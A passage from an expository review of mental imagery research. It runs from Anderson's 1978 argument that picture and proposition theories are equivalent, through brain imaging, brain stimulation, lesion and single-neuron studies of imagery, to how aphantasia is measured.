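|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the stem | 90° | 210° | 200° | 90° | 90° |
| Upper end of the curve | 63° | 183° | 173° | 63° | 117° |
| Lower end of the curve | 0° | 120° | 110° | 0° | 180° |
| Foot of the stem | 270° | 30° | 20° | 270° | 270° |
| Foot of the leg | 315° | 75° | 65° | 315° | 225° |

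Each step subtracts 10° from all five directions and leaves the other statements unchanged. After 12 steps, the directions match those of the stored R. A backward R would have the same lengths and the same angles between segments, but the upper end of its curve would be at 117° instead of 63°, so the model would output "backward".

This process never builds a matrix, so it doesn't need the detour in the proof. Both models take 12 steps for a tilt of 120° and 6 for a tilt of 60°. Cooper and Shepard's letters were rotated at roughly 360° per second on average. At that speed, each step takes about 28 milliseconds, and both models take about 333 milliseconds to turn the R upright from 120°. Anderson endorsed neither model, though he found the propositional one slightly more plausible.

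### Why not turn it over in one step?

Kosslyn and Pomerantz objected in 1977 that a propositional system should perform a 180° rotation more easily than a 45° one, because it could reverse its labels. Anderson replied that a computer needs no more operations to rotate an array by a large angle than by a small one.

The standard formulas for rotating a point (x, y) by an angle θ support Anderson:

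x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ

y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ

The rotation equations involve four multiplications whatever the angle is. For 180° they reduce to x′ = −x and y′ = −y, so a program can turn a letter upside down in an array by exchanging opposite cells. Every point then lands exactly on a cell, whereas after a 45° turn many points would fall between cells and the program would have to round them off. Kosslyn and his colleagues later argued that rotating in small steps keeps such distortions small, but this can't explain why people take longest over the 180° turn, the only one in the experiment that need not distort anything.

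In 1979, Kosslyn and colleagues asked why a propositional system would rotate the letter at all. In a picture, shape and orientation are part of the same representation, so the letter has to be upright before it can match an upright template. But in a typical description, the orientation is a separate statement that the matching process could ignore. This objection works well against some descriptions, but not quite against Anderson's, in which only the directions distinguish an R from its mirror image.

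Anderson's model could still avoid rotation by comparing two of the directions. The upper end of the curve is 27° clockwise from the top of the stem when the R is upright (90 − 63) and also when it is tilted (210 − 183). In a backward R it is 27° counterclockwise. One subtraction would therefore distinguish a normal R from a backward one at any tilt. Template matching explains why the depictive model would turn the letter upright. Nothing in the propositional model explains this, and neither model explains why people turn the letter gradually.

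### What experiments can still test

Anderson expected critics to say that one theory had predicted the results and the other had only been adjusted to fit them. He answered that theorists often feel that a format implies some result without deriving it. When they do derive it, they rely on assumptions about processes, so a successful prediction supports the combination of representation and process. He also thought that every current theory was wrong in many places, so revising one made more sense than abandoning it. These are reasonable answers, though a theory that needs a new process for every experiment gives researchers little guidance about what to test next.

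Theories of imagery can still be tested despite the proof. For example, a model of letter rotation in which every 10° step takes the same time predicts that response times will rise in a straight line with the angle. Cooper and Shepard found a curve, so that model is wrong whether it rotates a matrix or changes a list of angles. Anderson pointed out that refuting one model also refutes every model equivalent to it.

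Anderson added in a footnote that experiments probably can't identify a single process in isolation either. An experiment tests the whole chain from stimulus to response, so two different transformations can produce the same behavior if the encoding and decoding change to compensate.

Many of Anderson's colleagues reacted with disbelief or dismay because they thought his conclusion would make cognitive psychology impossible. He thought it only required a change of goal. No existing model came close to explaining all the results on imagery, and he considered building one that could explain them more worthwhile than deciding between pictures and propositions. Physicists had made progress while using both wave and particle models of light, each convenient for different calculations. Anderson even found the equivalences comforting, because a model with many equivalents could still be basically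 right if the brain turned out to use one of those instead.

### Does the map between theories exist?

Kosslyn and colleagues dismissed the formal proof as "totally uninteresting". In their view, it shows only that adding an operation and its inverse to any theory gives a less parsimonious theory with the same predictions. That is a fair description of f T f⁻¹ taken literally, but it does not apply to the propositional model of the R, which contains no canceling operations. So they spent most of their reply on that example, and complained that it was the only one Anderson had worked out.

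The computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth went further in *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978), denying that Anderson's theorem supported his conclusions. Hayes-Roth listed five fallacies, including the belief that an invertible function connects the states of competing theories. If real theories don't correspond state by state, no such function exists and the proof doesn't apply to them.

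A drawing of a wire cube shows how such a map can fail. Herbert Simon, in *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, notes that the drawing fits two solid cubes, because either of two square faces could be in front. A theory in which people store only the flat drawing therefore has one representation, while a theory in which they store solid cubes has two. Behavior can distinguish these theories because people report seeing first one face in front and then the other, even though the flat drawing does not change.

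However, the difference Hayes-Roth points to is in how much information the theories preserve. Simon describes a network of labeled edges and faces that marks one face as "front", and a depictive theorist could record depth in each cell of an array. Once both theories represent depth, a map between them is possible again. Hayes-Roth's objection is therefore a good reason not to assume that the proof applies to every pair of theories, especially when one is a sparse description. The objection doesn't apply when the description contains as much information as the picture, and Anderson had already excluded the other cases with his condition on f.

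Hayes-Roth also denied that a propositional model deserves as much credibility as an image model just because it can account for the data supporting image models. Nor did Hayes-Roth accept that propositional descriptions are parsimonious. The main positive claim was that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively, and that the difference between analog imagery models and their rivals seems to do so.

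Yet in a 1979 commentary on Kosslyn and colleagues, Hayes-Roth made a point very similar to Anderson's. Their program stored shapes in polar coordinates, as distances and angles from a center, and they thought this explained some of their results. Hayes-Roth replied that one could restate any such explanation in other coordinates by also replacing the transformations. For example, adding 10° to an angle in polar coordinates has the same effect as applying the two rotation formulas above to x and y. This translation between coordinate systems is a small-scale version of Anderson's f.

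Another objection in the commentary was that Kosslyn's theory predicted that large images would be faster to inspect but slower to rotate. Both predictions depend on assumptions about processing as well as on the array. Hayes-Roth and Anderson therefore agreed that format and process work together, but disagreed about whether differences in performance could still reveal the format.

### Pylyshyn on equivalent mechanisms

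Pylyshyn objected in 1979 that Anderson had described the normal situation of a science, in which more than one theory fits the available data. Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, repeated that an unformulated rival hypothesis is no reason to think a question has no answer. A claim about the mind can be true or false before anyone knows how to test it. He compared people who argue for indeterminacy to a crank who says that nobody can tell whether the earth is round or flat. The comparison is unfair to Anderson, who wrote out a rival account of letter rotation and explained how to construct others.

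Pylyshyn's more substantial argument depends on a distinction between weak and strong equivalence. Two models are weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also do so in the same way. The philosopher Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses a computer that receives the numbers 1 to 6 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. It might be calculating

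(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

or it might end the calculation with + (2n − n) instead of + n. Both programs return 727 for the number 7, and they will agree on every other number too. The difference is in the steps between input and output, and the longer program might reveal itself by taking more time.

Pylyshyn similarly thinks that response times can indicate how much computation a task requires, so a theory should do more than match them. He imagines two theories that predict the same times. One calculates each time with an equation, and the other derives it from the number of operations the person performs. Psychologists would prefer the second theory because the first doesn't explain the times.

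This is a good argument against a theory that only fits a curve to the data, but it doesn't distinguish between Anderson's two models of the R. In both, the number of steps determines the time. Buller defines two procedures as strongly equivalent if there is a map that gives every intermediate state and every transition in one a counterpart in the other. Anderson's construction provides such a map. His proof therefore covers intermediate steps as well as input–output behavior, though Pylyshyn accuses him of overlooking the difference between that behavior and evidence about the steps.

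Pylyshyn's other suggestion, that theorists should determine the functional architecture independently, does more to limit mimicry. They would have to specify the mind's basic operations and use the same ones to explain every task. Cognitive penetrability is his test for what to exclude from the architecture. If other tasks showed that people can add any number to a stored angle in one step, for example, theorists would have to explain why the 12-step model of the R uses such small steps. If translating between formats turned out to be slow, nobody could use f T f⁻¹ to explain a fast response.

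Such constraints can eliminate many rivals that fit a single experiment, but they may leave more than one. Evidence about the basic operations would come partly from behavior, and a rival theory could propose its own counterparts of those operations. Anderson answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). In his original article, he had already allowed that behavior might identify a unique theory if someone could justify limits on the theories to consider. But he thought the limits people used were unwritten "ground rules", which changed over time and between researchers.

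### Equal information at unequal cost

Simon's distinction between two kinds of equivalence helps show how much Anderson's proof depends on his assumption about speed. Two representations are informationally equivalent if each can be constructed from the other. They are computationally equivalent if extracting the same information from each also takes about the same amount of computation.

In Simon's example, a rectangle ABCD is twice as wide as it is high. A vertical line EF divides it into two squares, and a diagonal AC divides it into two triangles. Do the two lines cross inside the rectangle? One could prove it from axioms about lines, which most people would find hard. One could also use coordinates. If the rectangle is 2 units wide and 1 unit high, with its lower left corner at (0, 0), the two lines are

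x = 1

y = 1 − x/2

and they meet at (1, 0.5), which is inside. Or one could draw the figure and look. All three representations contain the same information, but for a person, the drawing takes the least work.

Anderson's map f guarantees informational equivalence, meaning that M* can reach the same answers as M. It doesn't guarantee that both do so with the same amount of work, so Anderson also has to assume that M* works fast enough to match M's speed.

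To match the timing of a program that uses another format, a program may have to work at a different speed on each task. A program can store a small ring as a matrix of nine cells or as an unordered list of the eight filled ones. If reading one cell of the matrix takes 10 milliseconds, the program can check whether a particular cell is filled in 10 milliseconds and find all the filled cells in 90. A program that reads the list one entry at a time may need to read all eight entries for either task. To match the matrix, it would have to spend 1.25 milliseconds (10/8) on each entry in the first task and 11.25 milliseconds (90/8) in the second.

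No single reading speed works for both tasks. Simon's looser version of computational equivalence allows one computer to be faster than another by a constant factor, but here the factor would have to change with the task. The list program could still imitate the matrix by reading quickly and then waiting 80 milliseconds before it reported the filled cells. Anderson admitted that mimicry might require operations that sometimes run more slowly than they could.

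This gives some support to Hayes-Roth's claim that formats can differ in performance. One representation–process pair can produce a pattern of easy and hard tasks much more naturally than another. But the differences depend on the processes as well as the formats. A machine that could check all eight entries of the list at once would look up a cell as quickly as a machine using the matrix.

Simon was nevertheless confident that experiments could identify mental representations, partly because he defined a representation as a way of organizing data together with the fast operations available for it. Calling something a list, for example, means the system can quickly find the next item, even if the items are scattered around the computer's memory. Simon's "representation" is therefore close to what Anderson called a representation–process pair, and Anderson agreed that experiments can test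 such pairs.

Simon tried an informal test by making the rectangle more complicated. People imagined another line from the upper right corner B to F, the middle of the lower side. This line crosses the diagonal at a point H, and its midpoint is J. Most people correctly said that JH is shorter than HF, but fewer than half knew that HF is twice as long. In the coordinates above, F is at (1, 0), H at (4/3, 1/3) and J at (3/2, 1/2), so the lengths are

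HF = √2/3 ≈ 0.47

JH = √2/6 ≈ 0.24

A system that calculated with exact coordinates would find the ratio as soon as it had the two lengths. The result suggests that people don't do this, but they could be using approximate coordinates or a coarse picture.

Simon believed that a network of labeled associations could store nearly everything in a visual image. But he thought people might need a "mind's eye" that worked with coordinates or a fine grid to notice a crossing that nobody had mentioned, as in the original rectangle. Once they had found the crossing, the network could store it. A computer can run picture-like operations on top of a system of lists. Whether the representation is a picture or a list then depends on which level of the system one is describing.

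### Parsimony and efficiency

Anderson hoped that parsimony, among other criteria, might show how many formats the mind uses. A theory with one propositional format is parsimonious because the same psychological laws should apply to words and pictures. He and R. Paulson found that new material interfered with memory for faces and for verbal descriptions in similar ways, and that faces and descriptions interfered with each other. These results favor a single format, though two formats could obey the same laws.

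Experiments by Cooper and Peter Podgorny, however, suggested that the mind uses more than one format. People took no longer to recognize polygons with 24 points than polygons with 6, but verbal material seemed to take longer to match when there was more of it. If everything were in one format, the mind would have to avoid using its fastest method on words, which Anderson thought "outrageously inefficient".

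But he wasn't sure that people had really processed all 24 points. The incorrect versions of the more complex polygons had more points out of place, so people could detect them while remembering a smaller share of the shape. Suppose 2 of 6 points have moved in one polygon and 8 of 24 in another. Someone who remembers three random points will notice a change 80% of the time in the simple polygon and 72% of the time in the complex one, even though three points are only an eighth of the complex polygon.

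A single format would be more parsimonious, but the mind might have several for efficiency. The programming language LISP originally stored everything in lists. A later version, INTERLISP, added arrays for information with dimensions and strings for sequences, because processing these as lists was very inefficient. Anderson found this a compelling reason to expect separate formats for spatial, verbal and abstract information. Simon also guessed that there were about three.

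Buller adds that the mind may not be very efficient. In a 1966 experiment by Saul Sternberg, people saw one to six digits and then decided whether another digit had been among them. They took longer when the list was longer, but the position of the matching digit made no difference. They seemed to search the whole list even after finding a match. If the match was second on a list of six, they would check all six digits when two would have been enough.

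This is evidence against rejecting a theory just because it describes a wasteful process. It also shows that waste is hard to judge from outside, since stopping to ask whether each digit matches might take longer than checking the remaining ones. Buller concludes that researchers can't identify mental procedures without also studying the brain processes that carry them out.

### The exception for the brain

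Anderson made an exception for physiological evidence from the start, writing that one could not establish the character of an internal representation "barring decisive physiological data". He imagined finding, for example, a grid of activity on the brain's surface that corresponded to a picture of an object. Someone could always explain the observation another way, but he thought that much skepticism would be unacceptable.

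Anderson accepted that finding such a grid was possible in principle, but he called it "unlikely". No neuroscientist had found direct evidence of images or propositions. The available evidence was mostly about differences between the two halves of the brain. The right hemisphere seemed better at spatial tasks and the left at verbal ones, which some psychologists took as support for separate formats. Anderson replied that the right hemisphere might store propositions about what people see, while the left stored propositions about what they hear or read.

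Alternatively, the hemispheres might perform different operations on the same representations. In a 1975 experiment by Karalyn Patterson and John Bradshaw, people memorized faces in the same way before two comparison tasks. The right hemisphere had the advantage when the faces were easy to tell apart, and the left when they were hard. Since the memorization was the same, the difference seemed to come from the comparison and not from how the brain stored the faces.

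Evidence about where in the brain a task is performed can therefore be as ambiguous as evidence about how long it takes. A grid that showed the shape of an imagined object would be much more informative, especially if later stages of processing depended on its layout. Brain imaging eventually let researchers look for such a grid in the maps of early visual cortex.

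## Brain activity, stimulation and damage

The first cortical areas to receive input from the eyes are at the back of the brain. They contain maps of the visual field, in which neighboring points in a scene activate neighboring patches of cortex. In 1982, Roger Tootell and colleagues injected monkeys with a radioactive sugar that active neurons absorb, then showed them a pattern of rings and spokes. A distorted copy of the pattern later appeared in primary visual cortex, or V1, the first of these areas. It resembled the hypothetical grid of activity that John Anderson had described in 1978, except that the monkeys had seen the pattern rather than imagined it. If imagining a pattern also produced such a copy, the visual buffer in Kosslyn's theory would have a location in the brain.

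Later visual areas are less suited to this role. According to Koenig-Robert and colleagues, a neuron in V1 responds to a region of the visual field about 1° across, while one in the inferior temporal lobe can respond to a region of about 30°. Neurons in later areas respond to more complex things, such as faces, but give less precise information about where something is.

### Looking for images on the map

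The map in V1 enlarges the center of the visual field, which is at the rear tip of the brain. Points further from the center are further forward. Jonathan Horton and William Hoyt estimated the scale in 1991. By their estimate, a point E degrees from the center of gaze is at a distance of about

D = 17.3 ln(1 + E/0.75)

millimeters along the cortex from the center's position. The edge of an image should therefore move forward as the image gets larger.

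Kosslyn and colleagues tested this in 1995 with positron emission tomography (PET), which measures blood flow. People closed their eyes and pictured objects from memorized drawings at sizes of about 0.25°, 4° and 16°. If an image is centered on the point of gaze, its edges are at half those angles, and the formula puts them roughly 3, 22 and 43 millimeters from the point in V1 that represents the center of gaze. Small images produced activity near the back of V1 and larger ones further forward, as expected if people use the map in imagery. But PET is too coarse to show whether the activity had the shape of the object, and spreading attention over a larger area might also move the activity forward.

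Scott Slotnick, William Thompson and Kosslyn tried to separate the effects of imagery from those of attention in 2005, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. Participants first watched two flickering checkerboard wedges rotate around a central point, which let the researchers map each person's visual areas. Participants then saw only the outer arcs of the wedges and either imagined the rest or just paid attention to where it would have been. Imagining the wedges produced maps similar to those from seeing them, even after the researchers allowed for the effects of attention. However, participants could see from the arcs where the wedges were at every moment, so the experiment does not show that people can produce such a map without visual cues.

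In 2006, Bertrand Thirion and colleagues used the known layout of the visual areas to infer from brain activity what people were seeing, then applied the same method while people imagined patterns. In five data sets, the method identified the imagined pattern more often than expected by chance.

Thomas Naselaris and colleagues extended this to complex scenes in 2015. They first recorded activity while people looked at photographs, and determined which locations, orientations and levels of detail each small cube of early visual cortex responded to. The participants then imagined artworks they had memorized. The researchers predicted the activity that each of thousands of pictures should produce and compared these predictions with the recording. They could pick out the imagined artwork far better than chance, and did better when they used the parts of the cortex most sensitive to these simple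 features. This is stronger evidence than a difference in overall activity, because general arousal would not make the activity match one artwork better than the others.

Researchers can also decode images from later visual areas. *Multivariate cross-classification* describes a study by Mark Stokes and colleagues in which a program learned to tell from brain activity whether a person was seeing an X or an O. It could then tell which letter a person was imagining from activity in the lateral occipital complex, an area that responds to shapes. In a follow-up, the program succeeded even when it had learned from letters shown elsewhere in the visual field. The shared pattern in this area therefore depended on the letter's shape rather than its exact position. Pearson, Naselaris and colleagues note that activity from seeing and imagining generally becomes more similar in later visual areas.

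### A meta-analysis without early visual cortex

Alfredo Spagna and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2021 when they combined the results of 46 fMRI studies, 27 of which examined visual imagery. Imagery reliably activated areas in the frontal and parietal lobes and a small region of the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the temporal lobe. The researchers found no evidence of activity in early visual cortex.

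A meta-analysis of this kind combines the locations where studies found increased activity, so it can miss a pattern that distinguishes one image from another without raising average activity. The result therefore does not contradict the decoding studies, but it counts against the claim that imagining something generally activates early visual cortex as seeing it does.

The average also depends on which tasks the studies used. *Network-Resolved and Frequency-Specific EEG–fMRI Representational Similarity Analysis of Visual Imagery* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes another meta-analysis, by Hawes and colleagues, that separated imagining objects from imagining spatial relations. Object imagery mostly engaged the lower visual pathway on the left side of the brain, including the fusiform gyrus, while spatial imagery engaged the upper pathway on both sides. Combining the two kinds of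 task could hide activity that only one produces.

### Disrupting visual cortex

A brain area that is active during a task might play no part in it, like the lights on the outside of a computer. In 1999, Kosslyn and colleagues tested whether people need early visual cortex for imagery by disrupting it. Participants memorized four sets of stripes, closed their eyes, and compared two sets from memory, such as by deciding which had longer stripes. PET showed activity in V1 during this task.

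In a second experiment, five people did the task after repeated magnetic pulses to the back of the head, which temporarily disrupt the cortex underneath. They performed worse than after a sham treatment that directed the pulses away from the brain. The pulses also impaired their performance when they could see the stripes. These results are better evidence than brain scans that early visual cortex contributes to imagery, at least when people have to compare fine details. But the sample was very small, and magnetic pulses can also affect neighboring and connected areas.

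### Imagery after brain damage

In 1978, Edoardo Bisiach and Claudio Luzzatti reported on two patients in Milan who ignored things on their left after damage to the right side of the brain, a condition called neglect. The researchers asked the patients to imagine standing in the city's cathedral square, facing the cathedral, and to describe what they could see. The patients mostly mentioned buildings on the right. When they then imagined standing on the cathedral steps and looking the other way, they mentioned the buildings they had left out before.

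The patients still knew about both sides of the square, but which buildings they could report depended on their imagined viewpoint. If they had lost half the entries in a stored list of buildings, they would have omitted the same ones from both viewpoints. But neglect is a disorder of attention, and it can occur without damage to early visual cortex. In 1993, Cecilia Guariglia and colleagues described a patient who neglected the left side of imagined scenes but not of real ones. Attention to images and attention to the visible world must therefore be at least partly separate.

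In 1992, Martha Farah, Michael Soso and Richard Dasheiff studied a patient who was having one occipital lobe, including its visual cortex, removed to treat epilepsy. Each lobe receives input from the opposite half of the visual field, so the operation would leave her blind on one side. Before and after it, she did Kosslyn's task of imagining an object getting closer until it overflowed the image. After the operation, her images overflowed at a smaller visual angle horizontally, but not vertically.

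A depictive medium in the occipital lobes would explain this specific change. Tacit knowledge could also explain it, because the patient had experienced a narrower visual field since the operation and could have imagined objects as they now looked to her. Comparing her with patients who lost half of their visual field through damage to the eyes or optic nerves would help distinguish the two explanations, since those patients' cortex would be intact.

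Other patients can imagine things well after losing most of their early visual cortex. In 2012, Holly Bridge and colleagues described a man who was almost completely blind because of damage to V1 on both sides. He still reported vivid imagery, and when he imagined things, fMRI showed activity in his remaining visual areas much like that of sighted people. This is strong evidence that vivid imagery does not require an intact V1, though people with an intact V1 may still use it when they imagine things.

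Damage further forward in the brain seems to matter more. *The Fusiform Imagery Node*, a 2026 review, argues that people consistently have problems with imagery when a region of the left fusiform gyrus is damaged or disconnected. Spagna's meta-analysis found activity in the same part of the brain. According to the review, this region supports imagery of objects, colors, words, faces and spatial relations, whereas neighboring areas each specialize in one kind of content.

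### A turning signal in a monkey's brain

Imaging measures the combined activity of many neurons, whereas electrodes can record individual ones. In 1989, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues used electrodes to look for mental rotation in a monkey. They trained the monkey to move its arm in a direction 90° counterclockwise from a light, and recorded neurons in its motor cortex before it moved.

Each of these neurons fires most for movements in one direction. To find the direction that the neurons signaled together, the researchers represented each neuron as an arrow pointing in its preferred direction, made the arrow longer when the neuron was more active, and added up the arrows:

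P = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

where cᵢ is a neuron's preferred direction and wᵢ depends on its change in activity. The resulting arrow P first pointed towards the light and then turned gradually to the direction of the movement, at an average of 732° per second. At that speed, a 90° turn takes about 123 milliseconds.

The sum, P, can turn even if no neurons represent the directions in between. If one group of neurons prefers 0° and another prefers 90°, P passes through 45° as activity shifts from the first group to the second, even though no neuron prefers that direction. Georgopoulos's group reported in 1991 that neurons preferring intermediate directions did become more active partway through, which supports a real rotation. The experiment is the closest neural counterpart to Cooper's probes, but the signal represented a planned arm movement, not the appearance of an object.

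### Neurons that respond to imagined objects

Researchers can record individual neurons in humans when doctors have implanted electrodes to locate the source of epileptic seizures. Koenig-Robert and colleagues describe one such study from 2000, in which neurons in memory-related areas of the temporal lobe responded to imagined pictures. Of these neurons, 88% responded selectively to the same things in imagery as in perception. But some neurons in these areas also respond to a person's written name, so their activity may reflect the idea of the person more than the person's appearance.

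In *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects*, published in *Science* in April 2026, Varun Wadia and colleagues recorded from a more visual area, the ventral temporal cortex, which helps people recognize objects. They recorded 714 neurons in 16 patients who were looking at pictures of faces, plants, animals, text and objects. Of these neurons, 456 responded selectively to some of these categories.

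To find out what the neurons encoded, the researchers needed a numerical description of each picture. They obtained one from AlexNet, an artificial neural network trained to recognize objects, and reduced its output to 50 numbers, or features. About 80% of the selective neurons (367 of 456) were "axis-tuned". Such a neuron has a preferred direction in the space of features, and its response r to a picture is roughly

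r = b + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₅₀x₅₀

where the x's are the picture's features, the a's are the neuron's sensitivities to them, and b is its baseline.

For example, a neuron with a baseline of zero might be sensitive to only two features, with a₁ = 0.6 and a₂ = 0.8. A picture with the features (2, 1) produces a response of 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. A picture with the features (2.8, 0.4) also produces 1.68 + 0.32 = 2, so this neuron's response doesn't distinguish the two pictures, but the response of a neuron with a different axis can. By combining the responses of many neurons, the researchers could reconstruct what a patient was looking at. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* also found axis-based coding in this part of the brain.

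Six of the patients then closed their eyes and imagined objects they had seen. Of the 107 axis-tuned neurons recorded in this part of the experiment, 43 (40%) became active again. Wadia told NPR, in WGCU's *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path* (2026), that these neurons did so "with roughly equal strength". The neurons' responses followed the same axes as before, so the researchers could use the code they had learned from perception to reconstruct the imagined objects. According to the Simons Foundation, which helped fund the work, incorrect reconstructions were often close, such as a pot instead of a teacup.

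This is the most direct evidence so far that seeing and imagining an object use the same neurons in the same way. Brain imaging could not establish this because separate circuits in the same area could produce overlapping activity (Fleming and Dijkstra, 2026, *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*).

The 40% figure is approximate, since with 107 neurons sampling error alone is about 9 percentage points in either direction. In an earlier analysis of 12 patients, about half of the neurons in this area became active again (Wadia, 2024, *How We Imagine*). Fleming and Dijkstra think 40% is probably a lower limit, because noisy recordings can hide an overlap. However, the activity was not identical when patients saw and imagined an object, since a program could distinguish the two from a small number of neurons.

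It is also uncertain how visual the shared code is. Fleming and Dijkstra report that visual features explained the activity better than the objects' meanings did. By contrast, *Semantic and emotional content of imagined representations in human occipitotemporal cortex*, an fMRI study from 2016, found that brain activity during seeing and imagining matched better for what objects are associated with than for their real-world size. The results may differ because fMRI averages over many neurons. AlexNet also learned its features by sorting pictures into categories, so they partly reflect meaning as well as appearance.

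### Castles on hills

Anderson, Salvo and colleagues (2026), in *Mental imagery and perception overlap within transmodal association networks*, studied less constrained imagery. (This is the neuroscientist Nathan Anderson, not the John Anderson of the 1978 proof.) Eight people each spent eight sessions in an fMRI scanner, producing over 60 hours of recordings in total. With so much data, the researchers could map each person's brain networks separately instead of averaging across people whose networks are in slightly different places.

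A preprint of the study, *Distinct distributed brain networks dissociate self-generated mental states* (2025), describes the method. Participants had seven seconds to read and imagine each of 200 prompts, such as "Imagine an art studio". The prompts covered scenes, faces, sounds, other people's speech and the participant's own inner speech. Participants rated how vivid each image was, and after leaving the scanner they answered further questions about what they had imagined. These reports were useful because prompts did not always have the intended effect. For example, someone who imagines hearing a couple argue may also picture them.

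The researchers then looked for areas that were active both when people imagined scenes and when they looked at pictures of scenes. In six of the eight participants, these areas were mainly in default network A, which is involved in remembering and imagining events, rather than in the neighboring visual networks. For speech, the overlap was mainly in the language network. Default network A and the language network are both association networks, which handle information from more than one sense.

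The study is good evidence that these networks matter for imagining everyday scenes, but weaker evidence that early visual cortex plays no part. The main analysis tested for activity that changed with what people said they had imagined, so it would have missed activity in early visual cortex that was the same for every prompt. Rodrigo Braga, who led the study, says in Northwestern University's *Imagination is more than sensory replay* that the findings refine rather than refute the theory that imagery reactivates sensory areas.

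### Imagining by suppression

Koenig-Robert and colleagues propose that imagery mostly suppresses competing patterns at early stages of vision, which would reduce the background firing of neurons that represent other things. This could also explain why some studies find early visual cortex involved in imagery and others do not.

A decoder can identify what someone is imagining from activity in a brain area even when that area becomes less active overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that neurons tuned to four different orientations each fire five times per second at rest. Imagining a vertical line might excite the vertical neurons, raising their rate to eight while the others stay at five. Or it might suppress the other three groups, lowering their rates to two while the vertical neurons stay at five. In both cases, the vertical neurons fire three more spikes per second than the rest,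 so a decoder could identify the line. But the average rate rises to 5.75 in the first case and falls to 2.75 in the second.

Brain imaging can't easily distinguish these cases, because fMRI tracks the input an area receives more closely than how often its neurons fire. The signal can rise while firing falls. Nobody has yet recorded the firing of neurons in a person's early visual cortex during imagery, so most of the evidence for the proposal comes from animals. In one experiment, stimulating an area in monkeys' frontal lobes that controls attention and eye movements made neurons in a visual area called V4 fire more, but only if there was already something in the part of the scene those neurons respond to.

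Other experiments are harder to reconcile with the proposal. In monkeys, signals from later areas can keep neurons in V1 firing for up to 950 milliseconds after a picture disappears. Koenig-Robert and colleagues reply that the picture had started that activity, whereas imagining something from memory begins without a picture.

In a 2023 experiment by Pace and colleagues, people looked at a striped pattern until their visual system had adapted to it. Looking at a faint version of the pattern then increased the adaptation, but imagining the pattern reversed the effect. This is good evidence that imagining a pattern is not simply like seeing it faintly, though the experiment reveals the activity of neurons only indirectly.

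The proposal limits suppression to early visual areas, so Wadia and colleagues' results from the ventral temporal cortex do not count against it. Its clearest prediction is that neurons in early visual areas will fire less on average when people imagine something than when they rest.

### Fine detail and open-ended scenes

Differences between the tasks in these studies may explain many of the conflicting results. Kosslyn and Thompson suggested in 2003 that imagery engages early visual cortex mainly when people need fine detail. Comparing the lengths of imagined stripes requires such detail, and reproducing a memorized painting may too, but imagining "a castle on a hill" does not. Nathan Anderson explains his own results this way in Science News Explores' *Imagination is not just replaying what we've seen and heard*, noting that early visual areas respond to features such as edges and colors.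 Kosslyn told the magazine that the findings did not surprise him because the prompts did not ask for detailed images. Spagna thinks such open-ended prompts are closer to everyday imagery.

Another study of imagined scenes fits this pattern. In *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI*, Nikolaus, Mozafari and colleagues (2026) asked six people to imagine scenes from memorized descriptions. They trained some decoders on brain activity from looking at pictures, some on activity from reading captions, and some on both. The decoders trained on both identified the imagined scenes best. This suggests that the mental images shared much of what pictures and captions have in common. But the participants had learned the scenes from words, so they had no particular picture to reproduce in detail.

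Timing may also affect whether a study detects activity in V1. *Visual imagery of familiar people and places in category selective cortex* (Scrivener, Teed and Silson, 2025) combined fMRI with scalp recordings of electrical activity, which show the timing of brain activity more precisely. When 12 people imagined photographs of people and places they knew, V1 became involved later than areas specialized for faces and places. If images start in higher-level visual areas and reach V1 only when people fill in the details, a task that ends early or needs few details might produce little detectable activity in V1.

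Not every result fits. Huang and colleagues had 13 people study pictures of objects, animals and shapes and then imagine them for 16 seconds at a time, which should have let them form detailed images. Activity in the participants' visual network matched that of an artificial model of vision while they looked at the pictures, but no network matched the model while they imagined them. With so few people and only 10 pictures, the study may have missed a weak match. *Distinct Top-down and Bottom-up Brain Connectivity During Visual Perception and Imagery*, a 2017 fMRI study, did find that imagery activated early visual areas, so using specific pictures does not guarantee either result.

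An experiment that varied only the required detail would test the explanation more directly. The same people could imagine the same picture and answer questions about its general layout on some trials and about the spacing of its lines on others. If the explanation is right, patients like the man with damage to V1 should describe a familiar room well from memory but have trouble comparing imagined stripes, however vivid their images seem to them.

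## People who report no mental imagery

Some people with healthy brains say they have never been able to picture anything. Researchers call this aphantasia, a term they also use for people who lose their imagery later in life. The neurologist Adam Zeman and colleagues introduced the term in 2015, but Francis Galton described the phenomenon as early as 1880. He asked people to picture that morning's breakfast table and was astonished when most of the scientists he questioned said they had no mental imagery. They could still give lifelike descriptions of things they had seen.

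People who deny having mental images do well on tasks that seem to require them. The philosopher Phillips, who considers himself aphantasic, calls this the puzzle of aphantasia. If people normally rotate a shape in their minds by turning a depictive image of it, those who lack such an image should either fail or do the task some other way.

### Who counts as aphantasic

Most studies identify aphantasia with the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire, which David Marks published in 1973. People picture four scenes, such as a rising sun, and rate four details of each from 1 (no image, only "knowing" that one is thinking of the object) to 5 (as vivid as normal vision), so total scores range from 16 to 80. Cavazos, Baskin and colleagues (2025), in *Living and learning with a blind mind's eye*, note that some studies count only people who score 16 as aphantasic, while others accept scores up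 to 23, 25 or 32. Someone could score 32 by reporting moderately clear images for half of the details and none for the rest (8 × 3 + 8 × 1 = 32).

Estimates of how common aphantasia is depend on these choices. Phillips gives 1–4% of the population, and Cavazos and colleagues give 2–5%.

The ratings are also hard to interpret. Schwarzkopf and colleagues point out that people might choose the lowest rating because they have no picture in mind, or because they have one but do not literally see it. In a survey of 230 people, about half of those who rated their image of a beach as clear said they saw an imagined apple only faintly, or not at all, against their closed eyelids. Phillips cites a 2020 study in which 30% of people with the lowest possible score reported brief flashes of imagery. About 30% of people with aphantasia say they lack only visual imagery, and about 24% say they have no imagery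 in any sense. A study that averages across people with aphantasia may combine people who do the same task in different ways.

### Rival patterns and pupils

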